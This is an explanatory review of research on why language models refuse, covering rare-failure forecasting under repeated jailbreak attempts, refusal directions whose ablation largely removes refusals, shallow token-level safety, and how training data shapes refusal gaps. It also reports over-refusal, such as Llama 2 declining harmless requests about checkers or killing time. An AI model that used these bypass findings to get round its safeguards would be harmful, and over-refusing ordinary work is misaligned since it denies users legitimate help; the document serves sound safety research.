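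For even rarer events, *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) splits each event into a chain of more likely steps and multiplies their probabilities. For example, nine steps with a probability of one in ten each give a combined probability of one in a billion.

Another approach is to extrapolate from a small test to a larger number of tries. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, assume that failure probabilities vary across requests according to a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. The attack success rate after N tries can then be predicted from the rate after a smaller number n:

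rate after N tries ≈ 1 − (1 − rate after n tries) × (n/N)^α

The exponent α depends on how many requests have a failure probability close to zero, and a smaller α means slower growth. If 40% of requests have failed after 100 tries, the forecast for 1,000 tries is 70% when α is 0.3 and 52% when α is 0.1. A ranking based on one try can therefore reverse after many. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) proves a similar result for models that repeatedly attempt to solve problems. The chance that a given problem remains unsolved shrinks exponentially with more attempts, but the average improves much more slowly if many of the problems are very hard. In tests by Feng and colleagues, forecasts for 1,000 tries based on 100 were off by less than 2 percentage points on average.

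A company preparing to release a model faces a slightly different problem, because it will receive many different requests and some will be worse than any in its tests. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, a study led from Anthropic, estimate the failure probability of each test request and then extrapolate from the ten highest. They found that the logarithm of the highest probability tends to shrink by a constant factor each time the number of requests grows tenfold. Here is an invented example:

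| Number of requests | Failure probability of the worst request | As a power of ten |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 10,000 | −4 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | −3 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | about 1 in 180 | −2.25 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | about 1 in 50 | −1.69 |

The exponent shrinks by a quarter each time the number of requests grows tenfold. If the company tests 1,000 requests and none fails more than once in 1,000 tries, it would therefore expect one of the first 100,000 requests to fail 2% of the time.

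Jones and colleagues tried this on Claude models from 2024, using requests about dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 requests to forecast results for 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. That is accurate enough to warn of a problem but not to rule one out. Most of these experiments measured the probability of one specific harmful text, which takes little compute but misses every other way of giving the same help. In a smaller experiment, they sampled actual answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and looked for a telltale keyword. These forecasts were right 75% of the time about whether the model would fail on the worst request more than half the time.

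There is little public evidence from repeated sampling of the leading models of 2026. *RefusalBench* tries each prompt five times, which can show that a model responds inconsistently but is too few to measure a rate of one in 10,000. Companies could run larger tests, since they have access to the model internals and records of real requests. Even then, the forecasts of Jones and colleagues assume that future requests will resemble those in the test. Angell and colleagues found that rephrasing a request, with no attempt to get around a refusal, could change its failure probability by several orders of magnitude.

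## What does refusal training change inside the model?

Refusal training gives a model an internal signal that makes refusals more likely, and it changes the opening words of an answer more than the rest. Researchers have seen both effects in open models, whose internal numbers anyone can inspect. They have also found that this signal is partly separate from the one for harmfulness, so a model can represent a request as harmful and still answer it.

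### From activations to a harmfulness score

For each token in a prompt, a language model computes a list of numbers, usually thousands long, called the token's activation. Each layer of the model in turn updates this list using the activations of that token and the ones before it. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's activation into probabilities for the next token.

An activation with only two numbers would be a point on a sheet of paper. Real activations are points in a space with thousands of dimensions. If harmful prompts tend to land in a different part of that space from harmless ones, subtracting the averages gives a direction that leads from one group to the other:

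r = average activation for harmful prompts − average activation for harmless prompts

Researchers compute r at one layer and one token position. The harmfulness score of a new prompt is its projection onto r, meaning how far along this direction the prompt lies:

harmfulness score = (h · r) / |r|

Here h is the prompt's activation, h · r is the sum of the products of matching numbers in h and r, and |r| is the length of r.

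Suppose the average is (6, 4) for harmful prompts and (3, 0) for harmless ones. Then r is (3, 4) and its length is 5, so the score is 0.6 times the first number plus 0.8 times the second. The harmful average scores 6.8 and the harmless average scores 1.8. Suppose also that the model refuses any prompt that scores above 4.

| Prompt | Activation | Score | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write ten fake reviews | (5, 3) | 5.4 | refusal |
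| How do I spot fake reviews? | (4, 1) | 3.2 | answer |
| A less familiar kind of harmful request | (5, 1) | 3.8 | answer |

The third prompt is harmful but scores just below the threshold. In a real model, the probability of a refusal rises gradually with the score instead of jumping at one value.

*Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026), a study of multiple-choice questions, computes r by subtracting the average activation for prompts the model answered from the average for prompts it refused. It then scores a prompt by the angle between its activation and r. Chat models refuse most plainly harmful prompts and answer most harmless ones, so grouping prompts either by harmfulness or by the model's response can mix up harm with refusal.

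### The single direction of 2024

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) reported the best-known result of this kind in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. They studied 13 open chat models from five families, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they computed candidate directions from 128 harmful and 128 harmless prompts and kept the one that best controlled refusals on a separate set of prompts.

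A score that correlates with refusal could measure a by-product rather than a cause, so the researchers changed the activations to see whether the answers changed. When they added the direction to a model's activations during harmless requests, the model refused them. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to give the health benefits of yoga, saying that yoga can be dangerous. When they prevented a model from using the direction, it largely stopped refusing harmful requests. They concluded that this one direction was necessary and sufficient for refusal.

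The effect varies more between models than that conclusion suggests. *Knowing without Acting* (2026) isolates a refusal direction in a different way and adds it to harmless prompts that the models normally never refuse. On one set of prompts, the refusal rate rose to 96% for Llama 3.1, but only to 42% for a Mistral model and 18% for Qwen 2.5.

### What the base model already has

Du, Li and colleagues (2025) compared base models with their fine-tuned versions in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*. Both versions stored facts in almost the same places. The direction that separates true statements from false ones was also nearly identical, but the refusal direction was very different.

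Researchers tested whether a refusal direction from one model worked in another. Adding Llama 3.1 8B Instruct's own refusal direction made it refuse 100% of harmless prompts, while adding the base model's direction made it refuse only 8%. But even without refusal training, the base model opened its answers to harmful prompts with a refusal phrase 21% of the time, and its direction worked quite well (85%) in a Tülu 3 model that had gone through supervised fine-tuning only.

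That Tülu 3 model also fits the single-direction account poorly. Blocking its own refusal direction lowered its refusal rate on harmful prompts only from 99% to 79%, whereas the same test on Meta's Instruct model lowered the rate from 98% to 1%. These figures are based on 100 prompts and a keyword rule for identifying refusals, but the difference is far too large to be noise.

The training objective may not explain this difference, because the two developers also used different data. The Tülu 3 model was trained only to imitate answers, while Meta's also had preference training. The two models do have something in common, since adding the Tülu 3 direction to Meta's model made it refuse 98% of harmless prompts. I would not conclude more than that about how each objective changes a model.

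### Several directions and a shared core

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for refusal directions by optimisation instead of subtracting averages. They found whole cones of them. A cone contains every mixture

r = λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λₙbₙ

where the b's are directions at right angles to each other and none of the weights λ is negative. Every model they tested from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families had cones with up to five dimensions in which the directions affected refusal. The weakest directions in the larger cones worked less well, though this decline was slower in bigger models, which have more numbers in each activation.

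Wollschläger and colleagues found that blocking one direction could weaken another at right angles to it in later layers, so directions at right angles don't necessarily belong to separate mechanisms. They then looked for directions that stayed equally strong at every layer when they blocked the others, and found several. In a small Gemma model, blocking four or more of these together had a larger effect on refusals than blocking the original single direction. This is good evidence for more than one mechanism, though the search may have missed some because it used the original direction to generate its target answers.

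The refusal direction also varies with the reason for refusing. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* compares 11 categories of refusal, including those for hate speech, requests with missing information and requests that treat the model as a human. The similarity between their directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. Yet adding any of them had much the same effect on how often the model refused, and refusals rose for harmless prompts as well as harmful ones. The choice of direction mainly affected the style of the refusal, such as whether the model cited a policy or asked for more context.

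The model's activations suggested that it used a core set of internal features for many kinds of refusal and added others for particular styles and subjects. Blocking the direction for safety refusals nearly eliminated those refusals, but the model still declined roughly 30% to 50% of the requests in categories such as missing information. A single direction can therefore be enough to make a model refuse without being the only cause of its refusals.

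### "This is harmful" and "I should refuse"

Models usually refuse harmful requests, which makes it hard to separate their internal representation of harm from that of refusal. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, studied harmful requests that a model answers and harmless ones that it refuses. They read the activations at the last token of the user's instruction and at the last token of the whole prompt, which ends with formatting tokens that follow the instruction.

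At each point, they checked whether the odd cases lay closer to refused harmful prompts or to answered harmless ones:

| Prompt | At the end of the instruction | At the end of the whole prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful but answered | closer to the refused harmful prompts | closer to the answered harmless prompts |
| Harmless but refused | closer to the answered harmless prompts | closer to the refused harmful prompts |

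So the first position mostly reflects whether the request is harmful, and the second mostly reflects what the model is about to do. The 2024 direction came from tokens after the instruction, so it probably represents refusal more than harmfulness.

Zhao and colleagues also ran a causal test. After each harmless instruction, they asked the model whether the prompt could cause harm, to be answered "Certainly" or "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

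This test shows that the two directions have different effects, but it is weaker evidence than the table above that a model can represent a request as harmful without refusing it. In an online discussion of *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, a reader pointed out that answering "No" is not the same as declining to answer. The researchers replied that the refusal direction may just make words typical of refusals more likely. "No" is such a word, so the refusal direction could produce it whether or not the model's activations represent the request as harmful.

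Fine-tuning provides further evidence that models recognize harm separately from refusing it. Zhao and colleagues found that models fine-tuned to accept harmful instructions no longer refused them but still recognized them as harmful, since the harmfulness signal had hardly changed. *HARC* (2026) also finds separable directions for harm and refusal.

Outside safety, too, recognising a problem with a request does not automatically trigger the refusals that safety training has taught. *Recognition-Refusal Misalignment in LLMs* (2026) examined the activations of 11 models on questions that have no possible answer. The activations distinguished these questions from answerable ones, but the direction that did so was almost at right angles to the safety-refusal direction, with a similarity of 0.087. The models almost never gave these questions a plain refusal.

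### The first few tokens

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) argued in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that safety training mainly changes the first few tokens of an answer. When they gave Llama 2 7B Chat 330 harmful instructions, 96.1% of its answers began with "I cannot" or "I apologize".

Their main measurement compared each chat model with its base model on harmful answers that the researchers had prepared in advance. At every position in an answer, they computed how much the two models' predictions for the next token differed:

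divergence = Σ p(token) × ln(p(token) / p₀(token))

where p is the probability under the chat model, p₀ is the probability under the base model, and the sum runs over all possible tokens. Suppose there are only two possible tokens. If the chat model gives them 90% and 10% and the base model gives them 10% and 90%, the divergence is 1.76. If the chat model gives 60% and 40% and the base model 50% and 50%, it is only 0.02. For both Llama 2 and Gemma, the divergence was much higher at the first few tokens than later on. Once an answer had begun to comply, the chat model continued it much as the base model would.

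In a second experiment, Qi and colleagues started the Llama 2 base model's answers with one of five refusal phrases. The share of instructions that got harmful answers fell from 68.6% to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the phrase, even though the model had no safety training. It had learned in pretraining that texts that begin by declining rarely go on to help.

Ordinary training does little to teach a model to refuse beyond the opening of its response. Human writers hardly ever write examples in which a response starts to help with something harmful and then refuses. In reinforcement learning, a model that already opens with a refusal seldom writes a harmful beginning, so the reward has little effect on what would come after one. The measurement is limited because it compares a chat model with a base model, so it picks up everything that fine-tuning changed, not just the effects of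 the safety data.

Later studies suggest that the depth depends on the training. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compares standard DPO with a version that presents the data in stages, and measures how strongly each suppresses the tokens of unsafe answers. Between positions 20 and 100, the average suppression across three models was 3.3 with standard DPO and 9.0 with the staged version.

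A model can still recognise harmful text later in an answer, even if training has changed its behaviour only shallowly. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) took the formatting tokens that normally mark the start of an assistant's answer and inserted them at later points in harmful answers. The activations at these tokens distinguished harmful from harmless text more clearly the further the answer had gone. The activations at the answer's ordinary tokens gave a much weaker signal.

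### When the model reasons first

Whether a reasoning model will refuse often seems settled early, even though writing out its reasoning first gives it more room to change course. Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, studied four open reasoning models and trained a simple classifier to predict the final outcome from the activation at the first thinking token. Given one refused and one answered prompt chosen at random, the classifier ranked them correctly 84% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The signal was weak through most of the prompt and rose sharply near its end.

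Reasoning after the first 20% had little effect on whether the models refused. Ri and colleagues cut the reasoning off at that point and sampled several endings. They measured disagreement as 4q(1 − q), where q is the share of endings that refuse, so an even split scores 1. The average was below 0.2, about what a 95-to-5 split would give. Switching reasoning on or off left the usual outcome unchanged for 70% to 97% of prompts, and it made no model better at both refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones.

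In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) sampled five lines of reasoning for each prompt and five answers for each line. Fixing the reasoning made it much easier to predict whether the model would refuse, so the reasoning does affect refusal. But many prompts led to the same outcome every time, and the effect came from the others.

Yamaguchi and colleagues selected 32 prompts per model where the outcome depended heavily on the reasoning. In a Llama model trained to imitate DeepSeek R1's reasoning, the first sentence of the reasoning often determined whether the model refused. One opening could lead to refusal every time, while another with almost the same meaning led to compliance nearly every time. In OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, which had learned to reason about written safety policies, the outcome was determined more gradually. The models also differ in size,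 so training may not fully explain the difference.

The two studies suggest that the 2024 finding carries over in a modified form. Most outcomes are settled by the end of the prompt or early in the reasoning, but for some prompts the outcome depends on how the reasoning goes. *ShallowDefend* (2026) shows that developers can also deliberately shift where the change occurs. It trains a model to assess the user's intent before deciding whether to refuse. The trained model then differs from the untrained version throughout the assessment, though the difference still fades once the model has stated its decision.

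Some reasoning models appear to lose their tendency to refuse just before they answer. In *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*, Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025) tracked a refusal score through the reasoning of models that often complied with harmful requests. The score stayed high during the reasoning, then dropped sharply at the last few tokens before the answer. Switching off 3% of the attention heads, the parts of the model that carry information between tokens, brought the attack success rate below 10%.

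Yin and colleagues interpret the high score as an intention to refuse that something later suppresses. But they trained their classifier on harmful prompts that the model refused and harmless prompts that it answered, so the classifier could not learn to tell harm from refusal. The score may have tracked recognition of harm instead, which would also fit more easily with Ri and colleagues' finding that the outcome is usually settled early.

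### Where a coverage gap can lie

If a model refuses most harmful requests but answers those on one topic, its activations may not represent these requests as harmful, or they may represent the harm without making a refusal likely. The refusal rate alone can't distinguish these cases, but a researcher with access to the activations can do so by measuring the harmfulness score at the end of the instruction. A low score suggests that the model doesn't recognize the harm, while a high score suggests that it does but that this recognition has too little effect on whether it refuses.

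Models probably answer some harmful requests because they fail to recognize the harm, and others even though they recognize it. Zhao and colleagues built a detector from the harmfulness signal in a Qwen 2 model and tested it on harmful prompts that had got past the model's refusals through persuasive wording. The detector identified 75% of them as harmful, so in most cases the model answered even though its internal signal marked the prompt as harmful. The model may have failed to recognize the other 25% as harmful, or the detector may have missed them.

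Recognition of harm may also vary more by topic than refusal does. Zhao and colleagues found that the harmfulness direction differed between categories of risk, while the refusal direction was more consistent. This fits reasonably well with *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, where the directions for safety refusals resembled each other more than they resembled the other refusal directions. Language could matter as well. *Minionese* (2026), a multilingual safety benchmark, points out that researchers first demonstrated the single refusal direction in English. Models can also refuse harmless requests if harmless wording in the safety data becomes a refusal trigger.

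A model that does not recognise a type of harm probably needs examples of it, while a model that recognises the harm but still answers may need far fewer. Yin and colleagues fine-tuned reasoning models only on the examples where the score dropped most before the answer, and got about the same improvement in safety with 1.7% of the training data.

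## Does the training data explain where refusals are strong and weak?

The safety data explains part of the pattern. Pretraining matters too, because models that learn to refuse from the same examples can still fail on noticeably different prompts. To test the guess that refusals are strongest where training examples were plentiful, researchers need a more exact version of it. The density hypothesis is one:

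A given model is more likely to refuse a new harmful prompt when its safety data contains more refusals of similar prompts, and when those prompts resemble the new one more closely.

If the training data explains where refusals are strong and weak, a model's refusals should weaken as prompts get further from the training examples, and extra examples on one topic should strengthen refusals on that topic more than on others. Models trained on the same safety data should miss the same kinds of harmful requests, and new safety data should change which ones they miss.

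### A simplified model

A simple formula expresses the hypothesis in terms of the log-odds of a refusal, the natural logarithm of its odds. Log-odds of 0 mean a probability of 50%, and positive values mean a refusal is more likely than not.

log-odds of refusal = b + w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ

Here b is the log-odds before any refusal training. Each s is the similarity between the new prompt and one training example, from 0 to 1, and each w is the weight of that example. To use invented numbers, suppose b is −4 and the safety data contains three refusals of requests for fake reviews, each with a weight of 2.

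| New prompt | Similarities | Log-odds | Probability of refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any prompt, before refusal training | none | −4 | 2% |
| A request for fake hotel reviews | 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 | −4 + 2 × 2.4 = 0.8 | 69% |
| A request for help with an unrelated fraud | 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 | −4 + 2 × 0.6 = −2.8 | 6% |

Helpful answers fit into the same formula with negative weights. If the data also includes a helpful answer about spotting fake hotel reviews, with a similarity of 0.9 to the hotel request and a weight of −2, the log-odds of refusing that request fall to −1, which is a 27% probability. The probability of a refusal therefore depends on the balance of refusals and helpful answers near a prompt.

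In the formula, many distant examples can also replace a few close ones. Twelve refusals with a similarity of 0.2 add as much as the three close ones in the table. With 50,000 refusals in the data, a similarity of only 0.001 to each would add 100 to the log-odds, so the formula predicts that the model would refuse to give a soup recipe. Real networks clearly depart from the formula here. Once the model already refuses prompts like a training example, the loss on that example is close to zero, so it has little further effect.

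The similarity of two prompts also depends on how the model represents them, which it learns mostly in pretraining and which fine-tuning changes. The model may represent two requests with no words in common as strongly harmful, and training it to refuse one could then make it more likely to refuse the other. This makes the hypothesis hard to test, because anyone who chooses the measure of similarity after seeing the refusals can make the hypothesis fit almost any result.

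### Harmless remnants of harmful prompts

The most direct evidence that refusals spread to similar prompts comes from harmless prompts that models refuse. For example, a request for help with a fake testimonial video is harmful, but it has harmless parts, such as asking for help, making a video and promoting a product. Fine-tuning raises the probability of a refusal given the whole prompt, so the model can learn to associate the harmless parts with refusing too. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) calls these harmless parts refusal triggers.

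To isolate them, the researchers had GPT-4o remove only the harmful content from the harmful prompts in a small safety dataset. They kept only the remnants that GPT-4o would answer, about 250 in all. GPT-4o then reworded each remnant in three increasingly loose versions: a paraphrase, a version that could drop one element of the request, and a version that could drop any number of elements.

Xue and colleagues tested the remnants on an "uncensored" Llama 3 model, which rarely refused anything, and on Meta's Llama 2 chat model. They fine-tuned both with α set to 0.2, which gave refusals a fifth of the weight in the loss. The table gives the refusal rates, as measured by a keyword rule.

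| Harmless prompt | Llama 3 before | Llama 3 after | Llama 2 before | Llama 2 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remnant of a training prompt | 3.6% | 71.4% | 22.2% | 66.9% |
| Paraphrase | 3.2% | 70.6% | 16.6% | 66.1% |
| Up to one element dropped | 3.2% | 64.3% | 14.9% | 62.3% |
| Any number of elements dropped | 2.0% | 45.4% | 3.2% | 31.7% |

The models refused the paraphrases almost as often as the remnants, so they had not just memorised phrases. They refused less often when the content of the request changed. When the loss included only refusals (α = 1), distance hardly mattered for Llama 3, which refused all the remnants and 96% of the loosest rewordings.

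The decline is weaker evidence for the density hypothesis than the percentages suggest. On the log-odds scale, fine-tuning raised Llama 3's refusals by about 4.2 for the remnants and 3.7 for the loosest rewordings, which is a small difference. For Llama 2, the increase was larger for the loosest rewordings, at 2.6 compared with 2.0 for the remnants. Before fine-tuning, Llama 2 already refused these vaguer prompts much less often, which can account for its whole decline. The conversion is rough because it treats each group of prompts as a single prompt and some of the starting rates rest on fewer than ten refusals. Still, the table is much better evidence that refusals spread to related harmless prompts than that they fade steadily with distance.

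Xue and colleagues also measured similarity inside the model. They fine-tuned Llama 2 with α at 1 and gave it ordinary user requests from Koala, a public dataset. For each request, they found the remnants with the most similar activations at the last token, averaging over the layers from the 15th onward. Refused requests were closer to their nearest remnants than answered requests were, whether the comparison used the nearest five or the nearest 20.

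This agrees with the hypothesis, but the measurement is partly circular. Zhao and colleagues found that activations at the end of the whole prompt mostly reflect what a model is about to do. This version of Llama 2 refused 95% of the remnants, so any other request it was about to refuse would probably produce similar activations at that position, whatever its topic. Activations from before the refusal training would make a fairer test.

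Another result does not fit a local account. When Xue and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 on the harmful prompts together with about 22,000 general instructions, it went from refusing no grade-school maths problems to refusing 96% of them, although maths problems do not resemble harmful requests. Replacing the general instructions with helpful answers to the remnants reduced this to 1%, even though the remnants have nothing to do with maths. The model seems to have learned to refuse broadly, and to have become more selective when it was trained on the contrast between harmful prompts and their harmless remnants.

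### Harmful prompts far from the examples

The density hypothesis is about harmful prompts, which are harder to test because most models' safety data is not public. In *Does Safety Training of LLMs Generalize to Semantically Related Natural Prompts?*, Addepalli, Yerram and colleagues (2024) found that the closer a harmful question was in meaning to one that models refuse, the less often it got past refusals. But they measured distance from the refused question, which may not resemble anything in the safety data.

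A seminar talk by Wang (2026), *On distance-dependent jailbreak refusal training*, describes a better design. It fine-tunes three open models to refuse 47 adversarial prompts from WildJailbreak that have many close neighbours in the dataset, then tests the models on 2,999 other prompts at varied distances. Distance is measured in each model's own internal representation of the prompts. The density hypothesis predicts that the refusal rate will fall steadily with distance. The text of Wang's slides describes the method but not the results.

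Other researchers have left whole topics out of the training data instead of measuring distances. In *Efficient Safety Retrofitting Against Jailbreaking for LLMs*, Garcia-Gasulla, Tormos and colleagues (2025) assembled 2,949 harmful requests and put each into 18 attack styles. They used DPO to train two Llama 3.1 and two Qwen 2.5 models on six broad topics, including cybercrime and hate. They then tested the models on illegal weapons and substances, non-violent crimes, and health, using attack styles that were also absent from training. The share of harmful answers still fell by 10% to 30%, and for three of the four models most of the improvement came from the first 2,000 examples.

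They then varied the number of topics and attack styles in the training data. More variety helped in some cases but made no significant difference overall, while more examples had a stronger effect. This doesn't fit the density hypothesis well, since a wider range of topics should bring the training data closer to unseen topics. The models' remaining weak spots also differed, even within the same family. But Meta or Alibaba had already given all four models refusal training. Topics that were new in this experiment may have been familiar from that training, and the extra examples may have strengthened existing refusals.

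Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem in *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas* by starting from a model without refusal training. They fine-tuned the base model Mistral 7B to be helpful only, after which more than 90% of its answers to harmful test prompts were harmful. They then trained it further on 500 helpful examples and 500 safety examples. The safety examples covered many types of harm in the broad version, but only one type in each narrow version, either harassment or illegal acts.

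The researchers also removed narrow examples that overlapped with a topic held back for testing, so the harassment data contained nothing about weapons and the data on illegal acts contained nothing about misinformation. Even so, the worst narrow model gave harmful answers about 56 percentage points less often than the starting model. The broad models, trained on the same number of examples, did better still. So the choice of topics mattered, but most of the benefit did not depend on examples of the tested topic.

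The wording of the answers mattered too. Del Pinal and colleagues produced four versions of each dataset, keeping the prompts the same but revising the answers to follow different ethical principles. After broad training, the safest model was the one trained on answers based on virtue ethics. After training on harassment alone, it was the one trained on answers based on judging actions by their consequences. Because only the answers differed between versions, the number of similar prompts cannot explain these results.

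A model can also need very few examples. In *Self-Jailbreaking* (2025), a paper on reasoning models that talk themselves into complying, training on harmless reasoning problems weakened a model's refusals. Mixing in as few as 50 examples of reasoning about safety was enough for a low attack success rate. Fifty examples cannot closely cover every kind of harmful request, so they probably restored a tendency that the model had learned earlier.

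These results count against a strictly local version of the hypothesis, in which refusals extend only to prompts that closely resemble the training examples. A looser version could still be true if the model represents all harmful prompts as somewhat similar. Hundreds of harassment examples could then together make the model refuse a request about weapons. But the looser the notion of similarity, the less the hypothesis predicts about which topics will have gaps in refusals.

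### The same safety data, different failures

If the safety data alone determined where refusals are weak, models with the same safety data would fail on the same prompts. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) tested this prediction with 150 small models of one billion parameters each.

Chang and colleagues took their base models from DataDecide, a public collection that includes 25 pretraining corpora, each used for three pretraining runs. The three runs differ only in their seed, which sets the model's initial weights and the order of the text. They gave all 75 models the same supervised fine-tuning and DPO, with the safety data from Tülu 3, and did this twice per model, changing only the order of the training examples.

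Each of the 150 models then responded to each of 3,212 adversarial harmful prompts 20 times at temperature 1. This gave every model a non-refusal rate for every prompt. The researchers correlated these rates between pairs of models, correcting for sampling variation. A correlation of 1 means that two models' rates rise and fall together perfectly from prompt to prompt, and 0 means that they are unrelated.

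| What the two models share | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Pretraining run and safety data | 0.984 |
| Pretraining corpus and safety data, but not the run | 0.811 |
| Safety data only | 0.779 |

Two models built on the same base model fail on almost the same prompts. Repeating pretraining on the same corpus considerably changes which prompts a model fails on, and using a different corpus changes this only slightly more. This order held for all 25 corpora. The gap between models that share a base model and models that share only a corpus also appeared at 150 and 300 million parameters.

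Pretraining runs diverge even when they share a seed. The researchers repeated one run twice with its original seed, so that only tiny rounding differences in the hardware and software could make the results diverge. The correlation among the three runs was 0.844, much closer to the correlation between unrelated runs than to the correlation between models built on one base model. Sharing only the initial numbers or only the order of the text made no detectable difference. Small differences early in pretraining apparently grow until they affect which harmful requests a model refuses after fine-tuning.

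A correlation of about 0.8 still means that all the models share much of the pattern. When one model failed to refuse a prompt at least nine times in ten, a model from another run on the same corpus also did so in 61% of cases, and a model with the same base did so in 75%. Complete reversals, in which one model failed at least nine times in ten and a model from another run failed at most once in ten, occurred on only about 0.2% of prompts. Models from different runs agreed more closely on plainly worded harmful requests, with a correlation of 0.89.

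The differences matter more to someone looking for a model's weakest point. Part of the test combined harmful requests with 91 attack templates, which are reusable wordings meant to get around refusals. The most successful template was the same for both models in 67% of pairs with a shared base model, but in only 27% of pairs from different pretraining runs on the same corpus. A model's pattern of failures was also enough to identify its pretraining run among the 75 every time, or 98% of the time using only 50 random prompts.

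The pretraining corpus accounted for 49% of the differences between models in how often they failed to refuse on average, as distinct from where they failed. The pretraining run accounted for 32%, and the order of examples in later training for 19%. The 49% is uncertain, with a 95% interval from 12% to 70%, and it changed with the judge. With a second judge, the corpus accounted for only 23% and the run for 49%. The main judge also missed many refusals. It put the average non-refusal rate at 53%, while a check against human labels suggested 28%. The difference between shared and separate runs is better supported, since it also appeared in 1,200 answers that two of the researchers labelled by hand.

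Chang and colleagues summarise two related findings. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues found in 2025 that even the random seed used for harmless fine-tuning affects how often a model behaves harmfully. In 2026, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro compared branches of a single pretraining run that differed only in the last 1% of the text. All the branches then went through the same further training. They refused similarly after the supervised fine-tuning stage but differently by the end of training.

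These results show that a list of safety examples is not enough to work out a model's gaps. They do not refute the density hypothesis, which compares prompts within one model. This part of the study varied the pretraining data across 25 corpora and kept the safety data the same, so it could not test the effect of having more or fewer safety examples of a certain kind. In the simplified formula, a new pretraining run changes the base value and the similarities, so the same examples lead to strong refusals in somewhat different places.

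### Replacing the safety data

In one further experiment, Chang and colleagues changed the safety data to check whether the differences between pretraining runs would persist. They took the three base models from their main corpus and replaced all 110,800 safety examples in the fine-tuning mix with the same number from other public datasets, keeping the number of refusals of harmful prompts at 52,123. The differences persisted at about the same size. But comparing models across the two sets of safety data also shows how much the failures depend on that data.

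The table gives the results for all prompts and for each of their two sources. About 45% of the original safety examples came from WildJailbreak's training data, and the replacement examples included none. The HarmBench prompts use jailbreak templates written by people.

| What the two models share | All prompts | WildJailbreak prompts | HarmBench prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run and safety data | 0.985 | 0.987 | 0.983 |
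| Safety data, but not the run | 0.814 | 0.854 | 0.773 |
| Run, but not the safety data | 0.558 | 0.390 | 0.821 |
| Neither | 0.470 | 0.339 | 0.684 |

Before the experiment, the researchers predicted that models from the same pretraining run would correlate above 0.811 even with different safety data. The correlation was 0.558, so replacing the safety data changed the pattern of failures more than a new pretraining run did. The researchers therefore limit their claim about the importance of the pretraining run to models with the same later training.

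The pattern changed most on the WildJailbreak prompts, for which the original safety data contained tens of thousands of similar examples. On the HarmBench prompts, the run mattered slightly more than the safety data. We would expect this difference if refusals depend on similar training examples, and it is the best evidence here that the safety data shapes where a model fails. However, it comes from only three base models and one replacement dataset, and the researchers decided to separate the two prompt sources after seeing the overall result.

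The direction of the change is harder to reconcile with the hypothesis. Without the WildJailbreak examples, the models should have failed more often on WildJailbreak prompts. The researchers also expected more failures overall, but the average non-refusal rate fell from 49% to 25%. WildJailbreak prompts make up 62% of the test, so if the rate on those prompts had not fallen, the rate on the HarmBench prompts would have had to drop by more than 60 points, which seems unlikely.

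WildJailbreak's helpful answers to harmless adversarial prompts may be part of the reason. A model trained on them learns that an elaborate or suspicious-looking prompt can be fine to answer. In the simplified formula they have negative weights, and removing them could make refusals of similar harmful prompts more likely without changing the number of refusals in the data. Chang and colleagues did not test this explanation, and the two datasets differ in other ways. For example, the original includes 225 harmful answers and the replacement has none.

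A direct test would vary only the number of refusal examples on one topic, then compare that topic with others. It would need several base models. In the 150-model experiment, a single model's average non-refusal rate typically differed from the average for its corpus by 3.4 percentage points, which could easily hide a modest effect of extra examples.

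## Why do models refuse harmless requests?

Models often refuse harmless requests because the requests contain refusal triggers, harmless wording that the safety data has taught the models to associate with refusing. In 2023, Röttger and colleagues suggested a similar explanation called lexical overfitting, in which a model reacts to a word such as "killing" rather than to the whole request. They suspected that "killing" appeared mostly in harmful prompts in Llama 2's safety data, and rarely in phrases like "killing time", but they couldn't check because Meta had not published the data.

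Lack of ability is a less likely explanation. The Llama 2 model was ten times the size of a Mistral model that refused almost no harmless prompts. It also often correctly interpreted the phrases that triggered its refusals. When asked about killing time at an airport, it first declined to promote harmful activities, then listed good ways to pass the time.

### Building harmless prompts that look harmful

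Random user requests rarely lead to false refusals, so researchers write harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. Röttger and colleagues wrote the 250 harmless questions in XSTest by hand, 25 for each of ten types. Some use a word in its harmless sense (buying a can of coke) or apply a violent verb to a harmless target (killing weeds). Others are set in a video game, ask for a definition or a historical fact, or request the private details of a fictional character. They also wrote 200 harmful prompts by changing the harmless ones as little as possible, so that "kill a Python process" becomes "kill a person". A model that decides based only on the word "kill" will therefore do badly on one set or the other.

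In 2023, Llama 2 with its original system prompt fully refused 38% of the harmless questions and partly refused another 21.6%. Without the system prompt, it fully refused 14% and partly refused 15.6%. It still declined to help someone beat their partner at checkers. GPT-4 fully refused 6.4%, mostly questions about fictional characters.

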